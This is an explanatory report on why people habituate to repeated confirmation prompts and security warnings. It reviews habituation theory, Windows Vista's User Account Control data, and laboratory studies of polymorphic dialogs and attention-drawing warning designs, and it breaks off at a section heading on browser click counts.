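# Habituation to repeated confirmation prompts and security warnings

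## What habituation is and how it differs from other reasons people click through

Habituation is the weakening of a response when a stimulus is repeated, for reasons other than tired senses or muscles. Psychologists have studied it since the early twentieth century, in worms and rats as well as people. In computing, it means that people stop reading a dialog box after seeing it many times. Designers put these boxes in front of deletions, downloads, payments and, more recently, the actions of AI agents, on the assumption that someone will read them before clicking.

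A bookkeeper might open thirty emailed invoices a day. Before each one, her mail program shows the same warning that the file may be harmful and asks whether to open it anyway. On Monday morning she reads the warning and checks the sender's address. By Friday evening she has clicked "Open" 150 times, every invoice has been genuine, and she now clicks without reading the warning first. If the next attachment carries malware, she may well open it too.

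The bookkeeper's box is a confirmation prompt, a dialog that holds an action until the user agrees to it. It is also a security warning, because it alerts her to a possible danger and offers a safe choice ("Cancel") beside a risky one. A box that reads "Delete 12 files?" is only a confirmation prompt. In a permission prompt, an app or an AI agent requests access to data or approval for an action. For example, a phone game might request access to the contact list, or a coding agent (an AI program that writes and runs software on a developer's computer) might request approval to run a command. The bookkeeper chose to open the invoice, so she knows roughly what she is confirming even if she doesn't read the box, but a developer who approves an agent's command unread may have no idea what the command was.

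### Habituation in its own literature

Thompson and Spencer produced the first list of the characteristics of habituation in 1966, according to the review *Habituation to pain*. Thompson and other researchers met in August 2007 to revise the list, and *Habituation Revisited* (Rankin, Abrams and colleagues, 2008) presents the result. They changed only a few of the nine original items in substance and added a tenth, on long-lasting habituation. *A Quantitative Account of the Behavioral Characteristics of Habituation* (Uribe-Bahamonde, Becerra and colleagues, 2019) reprints all ten. The wording is general enough to cover a startled rat, so the dialogs below are illustrations, not findings.

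Decrement is the decline in response as a stimulus is repeated. The decline is often exponential and levels off at or above zero. On such a curve, most of the drop in the bookkeeper's reading time comes early, perhaps before lunch on Monday. The response declines faster or further when the stimulus is weak or shown frequently, while a very intense stimulus may produce no visible decline. This is one reason to expect the response to a small gray box to fade sooner than the response to a full-screen red page.

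Recovery is the partial return of the response after a period without the stimulus. The bookkeeper reads the box again after two weeks' holiday, though probably for less time than on her first day. With each further round of clicking and rest, the response tends to decline faster or further, and some of the loss can last for days or weeks. Repetitions after the response has reached its lowest level can also delay recovery. Someone who has ignored a box 500 times may therefore need a longer break than someone who has ignored it 50 times, even though both behave the same way before the break.

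Generalization occurs when habituation to one stimulus carries over to another that resembles it. The bookkeeper's spreadsheet program has its own macro warning, with the same frame and two buttons as the warning she is used to, and she clicks through it the first time she sees it. Habituation usually carries over only partly. Researchers measure generalization by presenting a new stimulus and comparing the response to it with the response to the habituated one.

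In dishabituation, the response to a familiar stimulus rises again after a different stimulus intervenes. It is easy to confuse with recovery, but it doesn't involve rest. If a strange full-screen alert from the bank's website appears between two invoices, the bookkeeper reads the next attachment box, even though that box has not changed. The effect weakens as the interruption also becomes familiar.

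Sensitization is an increase in responsiveness, typically after something strong or alarming. For example, the morning after ransomware locks a colleague's computer, a bookkeeper reads every dialog box, even the routine ones. Strong stimuli can cause sensitization on their own. Prescott (1998), in *Interactions between Depression and Facilitation within Neural Networks*, notes that temporary sensitization may come before habituation, or lasting sensitization may replace it.

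Researchers agree on this list far more than on the mechanism behind it. *Context-Specific Habituation* (Dissegna, Turatto and Chiandetti, 2021) summarizes the theory of the Russian physiologist Evgeny Sokolov, who proposed that the nervous system holds a model of past stimulation and checks each new input against it. A mismatch triggers the orienting response, which turns attention toward something new. The closer the match, the more the nervous system inhibits that response. Sokolov's theory gives the most direct argument for changing how a warning looks, because an altered warning should no longer match the stored model.

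Groves and Thompson's dual-process theory of 1970 started from recordings in the spinal cords of cats. They found some neurons whose response fell with repetition and others whose response rose before it fell. The falling neurons belong to the pathway that links stimulus to response, and the rising ones to a system that sets the general level of arousal. What the animal does depends on the sum of the two. On this theory a jolt restores attention by raising arousal, so dishabituation is simply sensitization. Skin-conductance evidence described in *The mechanism of dishabituation* (2014) goes against that: for stimuli that meant nothing to the participants, dishabituation occurred independently of sensitization. (Readers who go on to the warning literature should know that Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, present the comparison with a stored model as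 part of dual-process theory. Dissegna and colleagues credit it to Sokolov.)

Allan Wagner's model of habituation, which Uribe-Bahamonde and colleagues simulate, treats the mental representation of a stimulus as a large set of elements, each inactive, active or refractory. Each showing of the stimulus activates a fixed share of the inactive elements. Active elements then become refractory, and a new showing cannot activate them until they have slowly returned to the inactive state. In the standard simulation, a showing activates 80% of the inactive elements, and at each time step 10% of the active elements become refractory and 2% of the refractory ones become inactive again. The first showing therefore activates 80% of the whole set. Thirty-two steps later, about half the elements are still refractory, and a second showing produces a peak only about half as high. Nearly complete recovery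 takes some 250 steps. A step does not correspond to any number of seconds, so the model describes the shape of the decline but gives no timetable for showing warnings.

Wagner added a second mechanism to explain habituation that outlasts a session. The surroundings become associated with the stimulus and bring it to mind in advance, so it is already expected when it arrives. If so, habituation should weaken in a new place. Dissegna and colleagues give the example of a bedside clock whose ticking goes unnoticed in the bedroom but keeps its owner awake on the sofa. Their evidence from humans is limited and mixed. In one experiment, people learned to ignore a distracting flash on a screen that showed a background scene, such as countryside. The next day, people who saw the same scene still ignored the flash, but it captured the attention of those who saw a different scene, such as an industrial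 landscape. However, a skin-conductance study found no such effect when the experimenters changed the screen background or the furniture. These results make it hard to predict whether a warning that people have habituated to would regain their attention in a different program.

Habituation is not a defect. *Habituation as optimal filtering* gives the example of *Mimosa*, a plant that folds its leaflets when touched and loses photosynthesis while they stay folded. In steady rain, it reopens them. An organism that responded in full to every repeat of a harmless stimulus would get little else done, and much the same is true of an office worker.

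### Five other explanations of a careless click

In everyday use, "approval fatigue" means careless approval after many prompts, whatever the cause. Habituation is one of at least six possible causes, and several of the others would need a different remedy.

Motor habit is the cause of clicking through that most resembles habituation. Vance and colleagues define a habit as a learned sequence of acts that a cue sets off automatically and that serves some goal. Habituation affects whether a person takes in the warning, while habit affects how they physically respond. Vance and colleagues also separate the two by kind of learning, since habit links a cue to an outcome and habituation involves no such association. Given the context effects above, this second distinction seems less firm than they suggest. The first still holds, and researchers can record a sign of habituation in the brain without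 any click. This sign is repetition suppression, the fall in a region's activity when the same picture returns.

The definition of habituation excludes fatigue, in the sense of tired senses or muscles. The Encyclopedia of Psychopharmacology's *Habituation* entry gives the standard test, which is to show the subject a different stimulus. If the response to the new stimulus is intact, or if an interruption revives the response to the old one, fatigue cannot explain the decline. Mental tiredness at the end of a long shift is a looser notion, but the same test helps, because a tired bookkeeper is also careless with unfamiliar dialog boxes and with her sums.

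A third possibility is that people skip the text because reading it is not worth their time. Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, makes this case for security advice in general. Advice is worth following only if the burden it adds is smaller than the harm it prevents, which he writes as ΔCost < Δp · H, where H is the harm to a victim and Δp is the reduction in the yearly chance of becoming one. Suppose an attack hits 1% of users a year and each victim loses ten hours cleaning up. The average loss is a tenth of an hour per user per year, so any precaution that takes more than about one second a day wastes more time than the attack does. For phishing, he puts direct US losses at $60 million a year, or 33 cents for each of 180 million adults online, which is the value of less than three minutes at the minimum wage. If those adults each spent one minute a day checking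 web addresses, the time would be worth almost $16 billion a year at twice the minimum wage.

Herley's arithmetic is hard to fault, but the result depends heavily on who bears the harm. If the bookkeeper spends five seconds on each of her thirty daily boxes, she spends about ten hours over a working year. If that lowers her yearly chance of an infection by one percentage point, reading saves time overall only when an infection wastes more than about 1,000 hours. Her own clean-up would take far less than that, so she has no reason to read if she counts only her own time. But an infection that idles fifty colleagues for a week wastes 2,000 hours, so her employer would want her to read. Herley's inference from behavior is weaker than his arithmetic. He treats users' disregard for advice as evidence of an implicit calculation, but they would also ignore it if they had merely habituated. Asking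 them does not show which explanation is right, because people habituate without being aware of it and can supply a sensible reason afterward.

The crying-wolf effect is the belief that a warning is probably false because earlier ones were. Herley's example is the browser's certificate error, which appears when a site cannot properly prove its identity. Almost all such errors came from legitimate sites with expired or mismatched certificates, while phishing sites mostly had no certificates and so triggered no error. He could find no evidence that a certificate error had ever saved a user from harm. In principle, the crying-wolf effect depends on how often a warning has been false, while habituation depends on how often it has been shown, so people could habituate to a warning that was right every third time without coming to believe it was probably false.

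This boundary is less clear than the two definitions suggest. Dissegna and colleagues describe a recent account of habituation by Hall and Rodriguez in which a stimulus loses its salience because nothing follows it. If that is right, a history of harmless warnings contributes to both processes, and a real harm should counteract both.

Finally, some users read the message but do not understand it. Herley cites research in which people took a picture of a padlock inside a web page as proof that the page was secure. Users who misunderstand a message in this way click wrongly the first time they see it. Habituation cannot explain that error, because habituation is a decline from an initial response. A study that records only later clicks will not distinguish misunderstanding from habituation.

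The table shows what each explanation implies for three events that a researcher can arrange or wait for. The entries are inferences from the mechanisms, and those in the last column are the least certain.

| Cause | After a rest | After a change of appearance | After a real harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habituation | Reading partly returns, less so after each cycle | Reading returns if the new look differs enough, then fades again | Reading rises with general alertness, perhaps only for a while |
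| Motor habit | The click survives the break | A new color does little; a moved button interrupts the click | The person means to read and clicks anyway |
| Fatigue | Care returns, for all tasks | No change | A short jolt |
| Crying-wolf effect | No change | No change once the user recognizes the old alarm | A large and lasting rise in caution |
| Reasoned decision | No change | No change unless the new design is quicker to read | A change only if the harm alters the user's estimate of risk or cost |
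| Not understanding | No change | No change unless the wording is clearer | More refusals, including of harmless requests |

Checking whether attention returns after a rest, and whether it returns when the warning looks different, distinguishes most of the causes. If attention returns after a quiet weekend, the cause could be tiredness or habituation. If it also returns mid-afternoon when only the box's appearance has changed, we can rule out tiredness. Polymorphic warnings, whose appearance changes from one showing to the next, are therefore useful as a research tool as well as a remedy. Users often click through for several reasons at once. The bookkeeper has probably habituated to her box, formed a habit of clicking it and concluded, correctly so far, that her invoices are safe.

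### Adherence, approval rate and catch rate

Researchers also measure clicking through in different ways. Adherence, which Vance and colleagues use in their field experiment, is the share of risky cases in which the user does what the warning advises. A fall in adherence does not by itself prove habituation, because a user may read every word and decide to take the risk. The approval rate is the share of all prompts, harmless and harmful, that the user accepts. The catch rate is the share of harmful requests that the reviewer refuses.

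Approval rates are the easiest of the three to collect, since any program can log its own clicks, but they are the weakest evidence. Suppose a reviewer sees 1,000 prompts, of which 30 should be refused. A perfect reviewer refuses all 30 and approves 97% of the prompts. Refusing 30 prompts at random gives the same approval rate but catches only 3% of the harmful requests on average, or 0.9 of the 30, and in roughly four batches out of ten it catches none. Someone who approves everything unread has an approval rate of 100%, only three points higher than the perfect reviewer's.

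If the number of harmful requests is known, the approval rate sets an upper limit on the share of them the reviewer caught. At 99% approval, the reviewer refused ten prompts, so they caught at most ten of the 30 harmful ones. But the number of harmful requests is usually unknown. A rise in approvals over several months could mean that the reviewer stopped reading, or that the requests improved and fewer deserved refusal. Either explanation could account for the high approval rates among users of AI coding agents. To tell them apart, an investigator has to know which requests were harmful, either by judging a sample afterward or by planting harmful requests among the ordinary ones and counting how many the reviewer refuses.

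## Ignored dialogs and the first varied designs, up to 2010

Jef Raskin, who started the Macintosh project at Apple, argued against routine confirmation prompts in *The Humane Interface* (2000). In his example, a user deletes a file, the computer asks "Are you sure?" and the user types Y. Because the answer is nearly always Y, the user soon learns to delete and type Y as a single gesture, and does so just as quickly after picking the wrong file. Raskin called this habituation, but in this report's terms it is mostly motor habit, because the user would still type Y automatically even if they noticed the box.

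Raskin also considered making the required answer unpredictable, for example by having the user type a word of the message backward. He expected that to fail too, because the user would attend to the puzzle and forget about the file. He preferred undo, which lets people correct a mistake once they have seen its result. Undo works well for deleted files but does not help someone who has typed a password into a forged bank page, so there is still a case for asking first when the harm is irreversible.

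Shostack + Friends Blog's *Blaming the Victim, Yet Again* (2008) describes the same gesture by a security engineer. The engineer's company had issued its own certificate for its mail server, so the mail program warned every time it started that the certificate was not a real one. The engineer learned "to whack the okay button before the dialog finishes painting." This is only one person's account, but it identifies a problem that better wording cannot solve, because the user dismisses the warning before its text appears.

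### User Account Control in Windows Vista

Windows Vista, which went on general sale in 2007, showed a confirmation prompt to a very large number of people. Fathi (2008), the Microsoft vice president responsible for the core of the operating system, explained the reasoning in *User Account Control*. About 75% of machines had a single account with full administrator rights, so any program the owner ran, including malware, could change the system without the owner's approval. Under User Account Control, even an administrator's programs ran with ordinary rights by default. When a program needed more, Windows switched to a protected screen that other software could not imitate and asked the user to approve.

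Microsoft had tried to limit the number of prompts before releasing Vista. *Reducing elevation prompts in RC1* describes "shims", small compatibility fixes that let older programs run without administrator rights. One shim reported the Windows version as XP, so that an outdated version check would not stop the program. But much software was still written to run with full control of the machine. In Vista's first months, users saw at least one prompt in half of their sessions (a session ran from logon to logoff, or at most 24 hours). Microsoft counted 775,312 different programs that triggered prompts, counting installers separately from the programs they installed.

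By August 2008 the number of programs and tasks that triggered prompts had fallen by 78%, to 168,149. The share of sessions with a prompt fell much less, from 50% to 33%. Windows itself produced about 40% of all prompts, so repairs to thousands of little-used programs made only a modest difference to how often a typical user saw one. Better software may not explain all of the improvement, because, as Fathi notes, people install programs and change settings less often once a computer is no longer new.

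Administrators on home computers approved 89% of prompts in the original Vista and 91% after its first service pack, a large update. Fathi worried that they were answering out of habit. Approval rates alone cannot confirm this, because most programs that people try to install are probably legitimate. A Microsoft laboratory study offers better evidence. Only 13% of participants could give specific details about why a Vista prompt had appeared, and some did not remember seeing one. With redesigned prompts, 83% could give such details. This suggests that much of the problem was the wording and layout, although the new designs also benefited from being new.

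One user complained about having to confirm what they had just told the computer to do, an objection very close to Raskin's. Microsoft's changes for Windows 7 mostly removed prompts of that kind. Microsoft's *User Account Control (UAC) quick update* describes a new default setting under which Windows asked when a program tried to change the computer, but not when the user changed a Windows setting. Microsoft's *What's New in User Account Control* adds that Windows 7 merged several consecutive prompts, such as those for file operations and for running installers from Internet Explorer. Windows 7 also offered intermediate notification levels, while Vista had only on and off. Computerworld's *Windows 7 will nag users 29% less often, Microsoft claims* reports the promised reduction. That figure is the vendor's claim about the number of prompts and does not show whether users read the remaining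 ones more carefully.

### Three laboratory studies of ignored warnings

Vista's records could not show how people behave when a prompt warns of a real threat, so researchers staged attacks in the laboratory and counted how many participants proceeded anyway.

Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues (2007), in *The Emperor's New Security Indicators*, asked 67 bank customers to carry out ordinary online banking tasks and made the connection look less safe at each login. They first removed the browser's signs of an encrypted connection, and every participant still entered a password. They then removed the picture each customer had chosen to help recognize the bank's real page. Of the 25 participants who used their own accounts, 23 still entered their passwords. Finally, they replaced the login page with a full-page certificate warning. Of the 57 participants whose behavior they could score, 30 went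 on to log in, including 8 of the 22 who used their own accounts.

Only the last of these steps tests a warning in the sense used here. In the other two, participants had to notice that something was missing, which is harder and doesn't involve a repeated prompt. The researchers also found that participants playing a role behaved less securely than those risking their own passwords, so studies that rely on role-play, including the first test of polymorphic dialogs, probably exaggerate how often people take risks.

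Egelman, Cranor and Hong (2008), in *You've Been Warned*, had 60 participants buy inexpensive items online and then sent them forged emails that appeared to come from the shops. Of these participants, 97% followed the link in at least one email. Depending on the browser, some then saw an active warning, which interrupted them, and others saw a passive one, which left the page usable. Of those who saw an active warning, 79% heeded it, while only one participant heeded the passive warning.

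The two active warnings also differed in effectiveness. In *Improving Computer-System Security with Polymorphic Warning Dialogs and Security-Conditioning Applications*, Villamarín Salomón (2009) reports that 45% of participants who saw Internet Explorer 7's active warning gave their details to the forged site, while none of those who saw Firefox 2's did. Egelman and colleagues credited the difference to appearance. Firefox's warning looked unlike any routine message, whereas Internet Explorer's resembled lesser errors that people were used to dismissing. This explanation relies on generalization and is plausible, but Villamarín Salomón notes that 80% of the Firefox group had never seen their warning before, while Internet Explorer's was familiar to the people who saw it. The Firefox warning may have worked because it was distinctive or because it was new, and two showings per person were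 too few to determine whether its effect would last.

In *Crying Wolf*, Sunshine, Egelman and colleagues (2009) randomly assigned 100 participants to five certificate warning designs, three from existing browsers and two of their own, and sent each person to a bank's site and a university library's site. One of the new designs was a dark red page with white text and an inconspicuous link to continue. The other first asked what kind of site the user was trying to reach and showed the red page only if the answer was a bank or a shop.

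At the bank's site, 55% of participants heeded the single red page, 45% heeded Firefox 3's warning and 40% heeded the two-page design. Only 10% heeded the warnings of Firefox 2 and Internet Explorer 7. Firefox 3's warning took several steps to override, so some people may have given up, and reading may have had little to do with its good result. At the library's site, participants ignored every design except Firefox 3's at about the same high rate. Many of them were staff or students of the university and had good reason to trust its library, so ignoring the warning there was not necessarily careless. Sunshine and colleagues concluded that browsers should show far fewer certificate warnings in harmless situations. That would help reduce both habituation and the crying-wolf effect.

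Sunshine and colleagues had just invented two of the warnings, yet in the exit survey 20% of those who saw the single red page (four of 20) and 5% of those who saw the two-page version (one of 20) said they had seen the warning before. Villamarín Salomón suggests that they confused the new pages with similar ones, such as the browser's "page not found" message. This bears on generalization, because a warning can apparently seem familiar the first time it appears, but the evidence comes from only five people.

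None of the three studies manipulated repetition. The researchers compared designs, browsers or groups of people, and used habituation afterward to explain why some warnings did badly. To test that explanation, they would have had to vary how many times similar people saw the same warning, or measure one person's response at each showing. Participants arrived with years of unrecorded experience of dialog boxes and with their own beliefs about certificates and risk, and either could explain why they ignored the warnings.

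### Shuffled options and audited answers

Brustoloni and Villamarín-Salomón (2007), in *Improving security decisions with polymorphic and audited dialogs*, tested the first countermeasure built on variation. They modified Thunderbird, an email program, so that clicking on a risky attachment opened a series of questions. These asked for information that the user had but the program lacked, such as whether the user was expecting a file from that sender. Depending on the answers, the program either opened the attachment or displayed the reason for not opening it.

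The first dialog box offered three choices. Users could leave the attachment closed, say that the message looked suspicious but they were curious, or say that they had reason to expect the attachment. Curious users got advice, such as to check by phone, but the attachment stayed closed. Users who said they expected it saw another list of choices, which covered points such as whether the sender was unknown, whether the sender was technical support, and whether the message mentioned a meeting they could not remember. One choice on this list opened the attachment.

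Users who wanted the file could lie in their answers. To make thoughtless lies harder, Brustoloni and Villamarín-Salomón put the options in a new random order every time and kept the final option to open the file inactive for a few seconds. The colors, frame and wording did not vary, so these dialogs were polymorphic in a narrower sense than later designs, which changed the look of the whole warning. Shuffling the options works mainly against motor habit, and the delay stops anyone who clicks before the text has appeared. Random clicking is also fairly safe, because most sequences of answers leave the attachment closed.

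Each participant played an employee of a fictitious company, choosing among job applicants in one scenario and handling insurance claims in the other. Each inbox held ten unread messages with Word attachments. Two of the attachments were necessary for the work, and the other eight were unjustified risks under the company's policy. Every participant did one scenario with Thunderbird's ordinary dialogs, which gave no warning, and then the other with the new dialogs. The researchers recruited people with office email experience and excluded graduates and students of computer science and electrical engineering. They dropped 5 of the 18 recruits for opening fewer than half of the unjustified attachments in the first scenario, which left 13.

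In a second experiment, seven new participants used audited dialogs, which kept the guidance and polymorphic features. These dialogs warned users that their answers might go to the company's auditors, who could suspend or fine them. For the experiment, software replaced the auditors and imposed a penalty seven seconds after a participant opened an unjustified attachment. The penalty was a three-minute suspension from email for the first offense and a six-minute suspension for the second. Each further offense brought another six-minute suspension and a $1 deduction from the participant's pay.

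The table gives the averages that Villamarín Salomón reports in his thesis.

| | Polymorphic: ordinary dialogs first | Polymorphic: new dialogs | Audited: ordinary dialogs first | Audited: new dialogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 13 | 13 | 7 | 7 |
| Unjustified attachments opened, of 8 | 6.31 | 4.15 | 5.29 | 2.14 |
| Necessary attachments opened, of 2 | 2.00 | 1.92 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Minutes to finish | 25.3 | 20.4 | 29.7 | 27.6 |

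With polymorphic dialogs, the share of unjustified attachments that participants refused rose from 21% to 48% (p = 0.003). With audited dialogs, it rose from 34% to 73% (p = 0.008). Participants still opened nearly all the attachments they needed, so they had not just become afraid of attachments. The dialogs also did more than distract participants from the decision by becoming a puzzle, which Raskin had predicted an unpredictable dialog would do. Distraction alone would have blocked necessary and unjustified files about equally.

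The time figures are harder to interpret because everyone used the ordinary dialogs first and had practiced the task by the second scenario. Neither design measurably slowed participants, and they finished about five minutes sooner with polymorphic dialogs, though that difference was not significant. The practice may have hidden the time they spent on the questions. The audited dialogs had a more obvious drawback, since a participant who opened two unjustified attachments spent nine minutes locked out of email.

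The experiments have more serious weaknesses than their small size. The researchers kept only people who had done badly in the first scenario, so some improvement in the second was likely whichever dialogs they saw. This is regression to the mean, since someone who opens seven bad attachments partly by bad luck will tend to open fewer next time. There was no control group that used the ordinary dialogs twice, which would have shown how large this effect was. The new dialogs also combined guidance, shuffled options and a delay, while the ordinary ones had no warning, so good advice with the options in a fixed order might have done as well. Villamarín Salomón says he needed this number of participants to reach significance, which leaves it unclear whether he had fixed the number in advance.

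Villamarín Salomón found that participants accepted the first few unjustified attachments about as often with the varied dialogs as with the ordinary ones. After about three, acceptance fell by an average of 36 percentage points relative to the ordinary dialogs, and it had not recovered by the end of the session. With audited dialogs, the fall came after about two and averaged 58 points. His explanation is that people learned how much effort, or punishment, a bad attachment would bring, and adjusted. This seems right to me because it fits the timing. If variation worked by making a familiar dialog feel new, the benefit should have been largest at the first showing and smaller later. But his explanation also makes the study weaker evidence about habituation than it is usually taken to be.

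Participants disliked the penalties. When Villamarín Salomón asked whether they would recommend the design to a friend, they rated audited dialogs 1.9 out of 5 and polymorphic ones 3.1. Some thought the penalties unfair because they had trusted a message that seemed to come from a coworker. In a later experiment, he rewarded good decisions with praise and prizes instead. Participants then opened 20% of unjustified attachments, down from 82%. Seven of the original twelve took part in a further session several weeks later and opened none, but they may have been the more careful ones.

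### A consent dialog that resembled a license agreement

In *Trained to accept?*, Böhme and Köpsell (2010) worked with far more people and outside the laboratory. They showed 80,000 users of an online privacy tool one of twelve versions of a consent dialog, in a 2 × 2 × 3 design. Among other things, the versions differed in how politely they made the request and whether the button text presented the decision as voluntary. They also recorded how long users took and whether they consulted the online help, as signs of whether users had thought about the answer.

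In Böhme and Köpsell's study, polite requests and buttons that pointed to a free choice each made users less likely to consent, although findings in social psychology suggest that people agree more readily to a polite request. Users consented more often the more the dialog resembled an end-user license agreement, the legal text that a program shows before installation. Böhme and Köpsell concluded that people had become used to dialogs that leave no real choice and accepted anything that looked like one. They also found hints of a small positive effect of politeness, but the tendency to answer without thinking outweighed it.

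Other evidence suggests that few people read license agreements. In *Empirical Studies on Software Notices to Inform Policy Makers and Usability Designers*, Grossklags and Good examined the agreements of 50 popular programs and found them hard to access and to read. They also studied 64 users installing software and found that the agreements did not achieve informed consent. MeasuringU's *Do Users Read License Agreements?* reports that some 2,500 users spent a median of six seconds on a license page. It also quotes a CHI conference paper, probably Böhme and Köpsell's, which found that more than half of users spent less than eight seconds on a notice. That is too little time to read the whole text, though a quick reader could read a heading and the buttons.

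The users of the privacy tool had no long history with this dialog, so its repetition cannot easily explain their behavior. Generalization predicts the effect of resemblance, which appeared among people who cared enough about privacy to install special software.

It is less clear what users had carried over from earlier dialogs. Someone who refuses a license agreement usually cannot use the program, so people who have installed software for years have sensibly learned to click "accept" to continue. A user who applied that rule to the new dialog would answer just as quickly as one who had habituated and hardly noticed the text. To tell these users apart, researchers would have to control how many earlier dialogs each person had seen and what happened when they refused, which is hardly possible with 80,000 people they do not know.

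## Experiments on repetition and counts of real browser clicks, 2012 to 2018

In *Your Attention Please* (2013), Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues controlled repetition by showing people an invented dialog dozens of times within a few minutes. They also tested several attractors, which are design elements that draw the eye to the important part of a dialog or delay the click until the user has had a chance to see that part.

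### Attractors at first sight

The researchers first tested people who had never seen an attractor. They hired workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, to review three online games. The researchers secretly ran the third game's site, which claimed to need a new version of a Microsoft plug-in and displayed an imitation Windows installation dialog. Some workers saw "Microsoft Corporation" as the publisher, and others saw "Miicr0s0ft Corporation", spelled with zeros. In all, 2,277 people saw the dialog, once each.

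With the ordinary dialog, 61% installed the software from the misspelled publisher and 63% installed it from the real one, so the name made almost no difference. Printing the name in yellow on black cut installations from the misspelled publisher to 39%, and making people type the name cut them to 32%. Installations from the real publisher stayed near their usual level, at 65% and 60%. These two designs therefore drew attention to the name rather than discouraging installation in general.

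Paying attention to the dialog did not always stop people from installing the software. Of the 31 people who typed the misspelled name and then installed it, 23 could pick that name from a list afterward. In pilot tests, people who had spotted the error often said they felt safe because they had antivirus software. They had read the dialog and judged the risk acceptable, and an attractor can do little to change that judgment.

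In a second experiment, the game requested either a harmless website cookie or access to every file on the computer. With an ordinary dialog, 51% of people granted access to the files and 57% allowed the cookie. With a moving highlight and a ten-second delay, those figures fell to 19% and 24%. Most people apparently gave up waiting whatever the request was, so the drop in file access seems to reflect impatience rather than vigilance. The groups that saw attractors were small, with about 30 to 40 people each.

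### The same dialog fifty times

In the experiment on repetition, Bravo-Lillo and colleagues told workers to answer as many dialogs as they could in five minutes. Each dialog had a status line showing how many they had answered so far. At first, only the "Yes" button worked. After 150 seconds, the "No" button became available and the status line changed to an instruction to press it to finish early. Finishing early did not reduce workers' pay, so anyone who read the instruction had a good reason to follow it. The researchers measured the share of people who pressed "No" the first time they could.

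Among participants who saw the ordinary dialog, 14% did. The median participant in that group had already dismissed 54 dialogs, taking about ten seconds on the first but only about one second by the end. The instruction stayed in every later dialog, but another 61% did not press "No" until at least the fourth time it appeared.

| Design | Pressed "No" at once | Median seconds, first dialog | Median seconds, last dialog before the change | Median dialogs before the change |
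|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dialog | 14% | 10.5 | 1.1 | 54 |
| Yellow text on black | 15% | 9.7 | 1.0 | 50 |
| Moving highlight, then a delay | 59% | 14.8 | 7.5 | 15 |
| Moving highlight, then text that appears gradually | 56% | 13.5 | 7.4 | 15 |
| Moving highlight, then swiping | 43% | 29.7 | 4.5 | 18 |
| Swiping over the text | 58% | 37.0 | 5.1 | 17 |
| Typing the text | 73% | 57.9 | 15.9 | 6 |

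Users swiped by moving the mouse pointer across the status line from left to right, and "Yes" stayed inactive until they did. Adding the moving highlight made swiping less effective. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues suspect that the highlight and the green arrow behind the text made the text harder to read.

The yellow text helped considerably in the installation experiment but made no difference here. Habituation would produce this result, since people stop noticing a color by the fiftieth time they see it, even if it stood out at first. The two tasks differed in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

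Typing had the best result but took the longest. At these speeds, the bookkeeper with thirty attachments a day would spend about half a minute daily on ordinary dialogs, two and a half minutes swiping or eight minutes typing. Typing also had an advantage in the test because it was so slow that the median participant had seen only six dialogs when the message changed. The researchers anticipated part of this problem and ran a second group with ordinary dialogs, whose message changed after 22 dialogs. Only 13% of that group responded at once. This group allows a reasonably fair comparison with swiping, but not with typing.

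A larger weakness in the design was that every group had seen the dialog many times, so an attractor could have done well either because it resisted habituation or because it was better from the start.

### Four levels of repetition

A year later, *Harder to Ignore?*, by Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, added the missing groups. Bravo-Lillo's doctoral thesis, *Improving Computer Security Dialogs* (2014), describes the design. The message changed after 1, 3 or 20 dialogs, or after 150 seconds. The researchers tested each of these four conditions with six dialog designs, one ordinary and five with attractors, which made 24 groups. Each dialog appeared at a random position in the browser window, so participants could not keep clicking in one place. That should have weakened motor habit but did not remove it, because "Yes" was always the answer.

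With the ordinary dialog, the share of people who responded to the change fell more than threefold between the lowest and highest levels of repetition. *Replication* (Busse, Fahl and colleagues, 2019) reprints the counts for the first three levels. 50 of 106 people responded after one dialog (47%), 43 of 107 after three (40%), and 24 of 114 after twenty (21%). The share fell by a factor of 2.2 across these levels, so the threefold figure must come from the 150-second group, in which fewer than 16% can have responded.

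Habituation can explain the fall from 47% to 21%, but not why 53% of participants missed the instruction after only one earlier dialog, when they had hardly had time to habituate to it.

Attractors that only delayed the click lost some of their effect with repetition, though they still did better than the ordinary dialog. Swiping and typing, which made people interact with the text, lost none. For swiping, the shares were 58%, 58% and 55% at the first three levels. Its lead over the ordinary dialog grew from about 10 percentage points after one dialog to 34 after twenty, so most of its benefit came from preventing the decline. Swiping probably kept its effect because users have to look at the text to swipe across it, whereas they can look elsewhere during a delay.

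Busse and colleagues then reran part of this experiment with the original software, and the result was less encouraging.

| Dialogs before the change | Ordinary, 2014 | Ordinary, rerun | Swiping, 2014 | Swiping, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 28% | 58% | 55% |
| 3 | 40% | 22% | 58% | 44% |
| 20 | 21% | 15% | 55% | 37% |

Swiping still did better than the ordinary dialog at every level, but this time it also declined, from 55% to 37%. Comparing those two proportions gives a p-value of about 0.015, so a drop this large would be unlikely by chance alone. After twenty dialogs, participants took a median of 4.7 seconds to swipe, compared with 3.9 in the original experiment. Busse and colleagues suggest that the people who work on Mechanical Turk may have changed since then, or become more experienced with studies. The claim that swiping is immune to habituation is based on one experiment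 and did not hold in the next.

They also ran a new version with money at stake. Two groups earned a bonus, either 2.5 or 10 cents, each time they accepted a message signed by the University of Bonn, up to a total of 50 cents. If they accepted one signed "Unknown", they lost everything they had earned, although all participants could in fact collect the full amount afterward. A third group had no bonus. Among the 1,236 people whose data were kept, the small bonus lowered the share of wrong choices by about 12 percentage points and the larger one by about 14. Seeing 20 earlier dialogs instead of one raised it by about 16 points, but in this version swiping canceled nearly all of that increase.

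Bad messages were also rarer in the groups with more repetition. After the first test dialog, about half of the messages were bad for people who had seen one earlier dialog, but only about one in twenty for those who had seen twenty. Someone who expects every second message to be bad will look harder than someone who expects one in twenty, even if both have seen the same number of dialogs. The 16-point rise therefore combines the effects of repetition and rarity.

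In the earlier experiments, participants had no use for the status line until the moment it mattered, and the instructions rewarded speed. Ignoring it was sensible, much as Herley argues about security advice in general, so some of the decline in attention may have come from a decision to stop reading. The experiments also showed participants in minutes what a user normally sees over weeks, with no overnight rest in which attention might recover. Vance and colleagues later followed people's responses to app permissions over three weeks of ordinary use. Still, unlike the studies of the previous decade, the experiments by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues varied only the number of showings, and they found that attention fell with repetition.

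### Counts from real browsers

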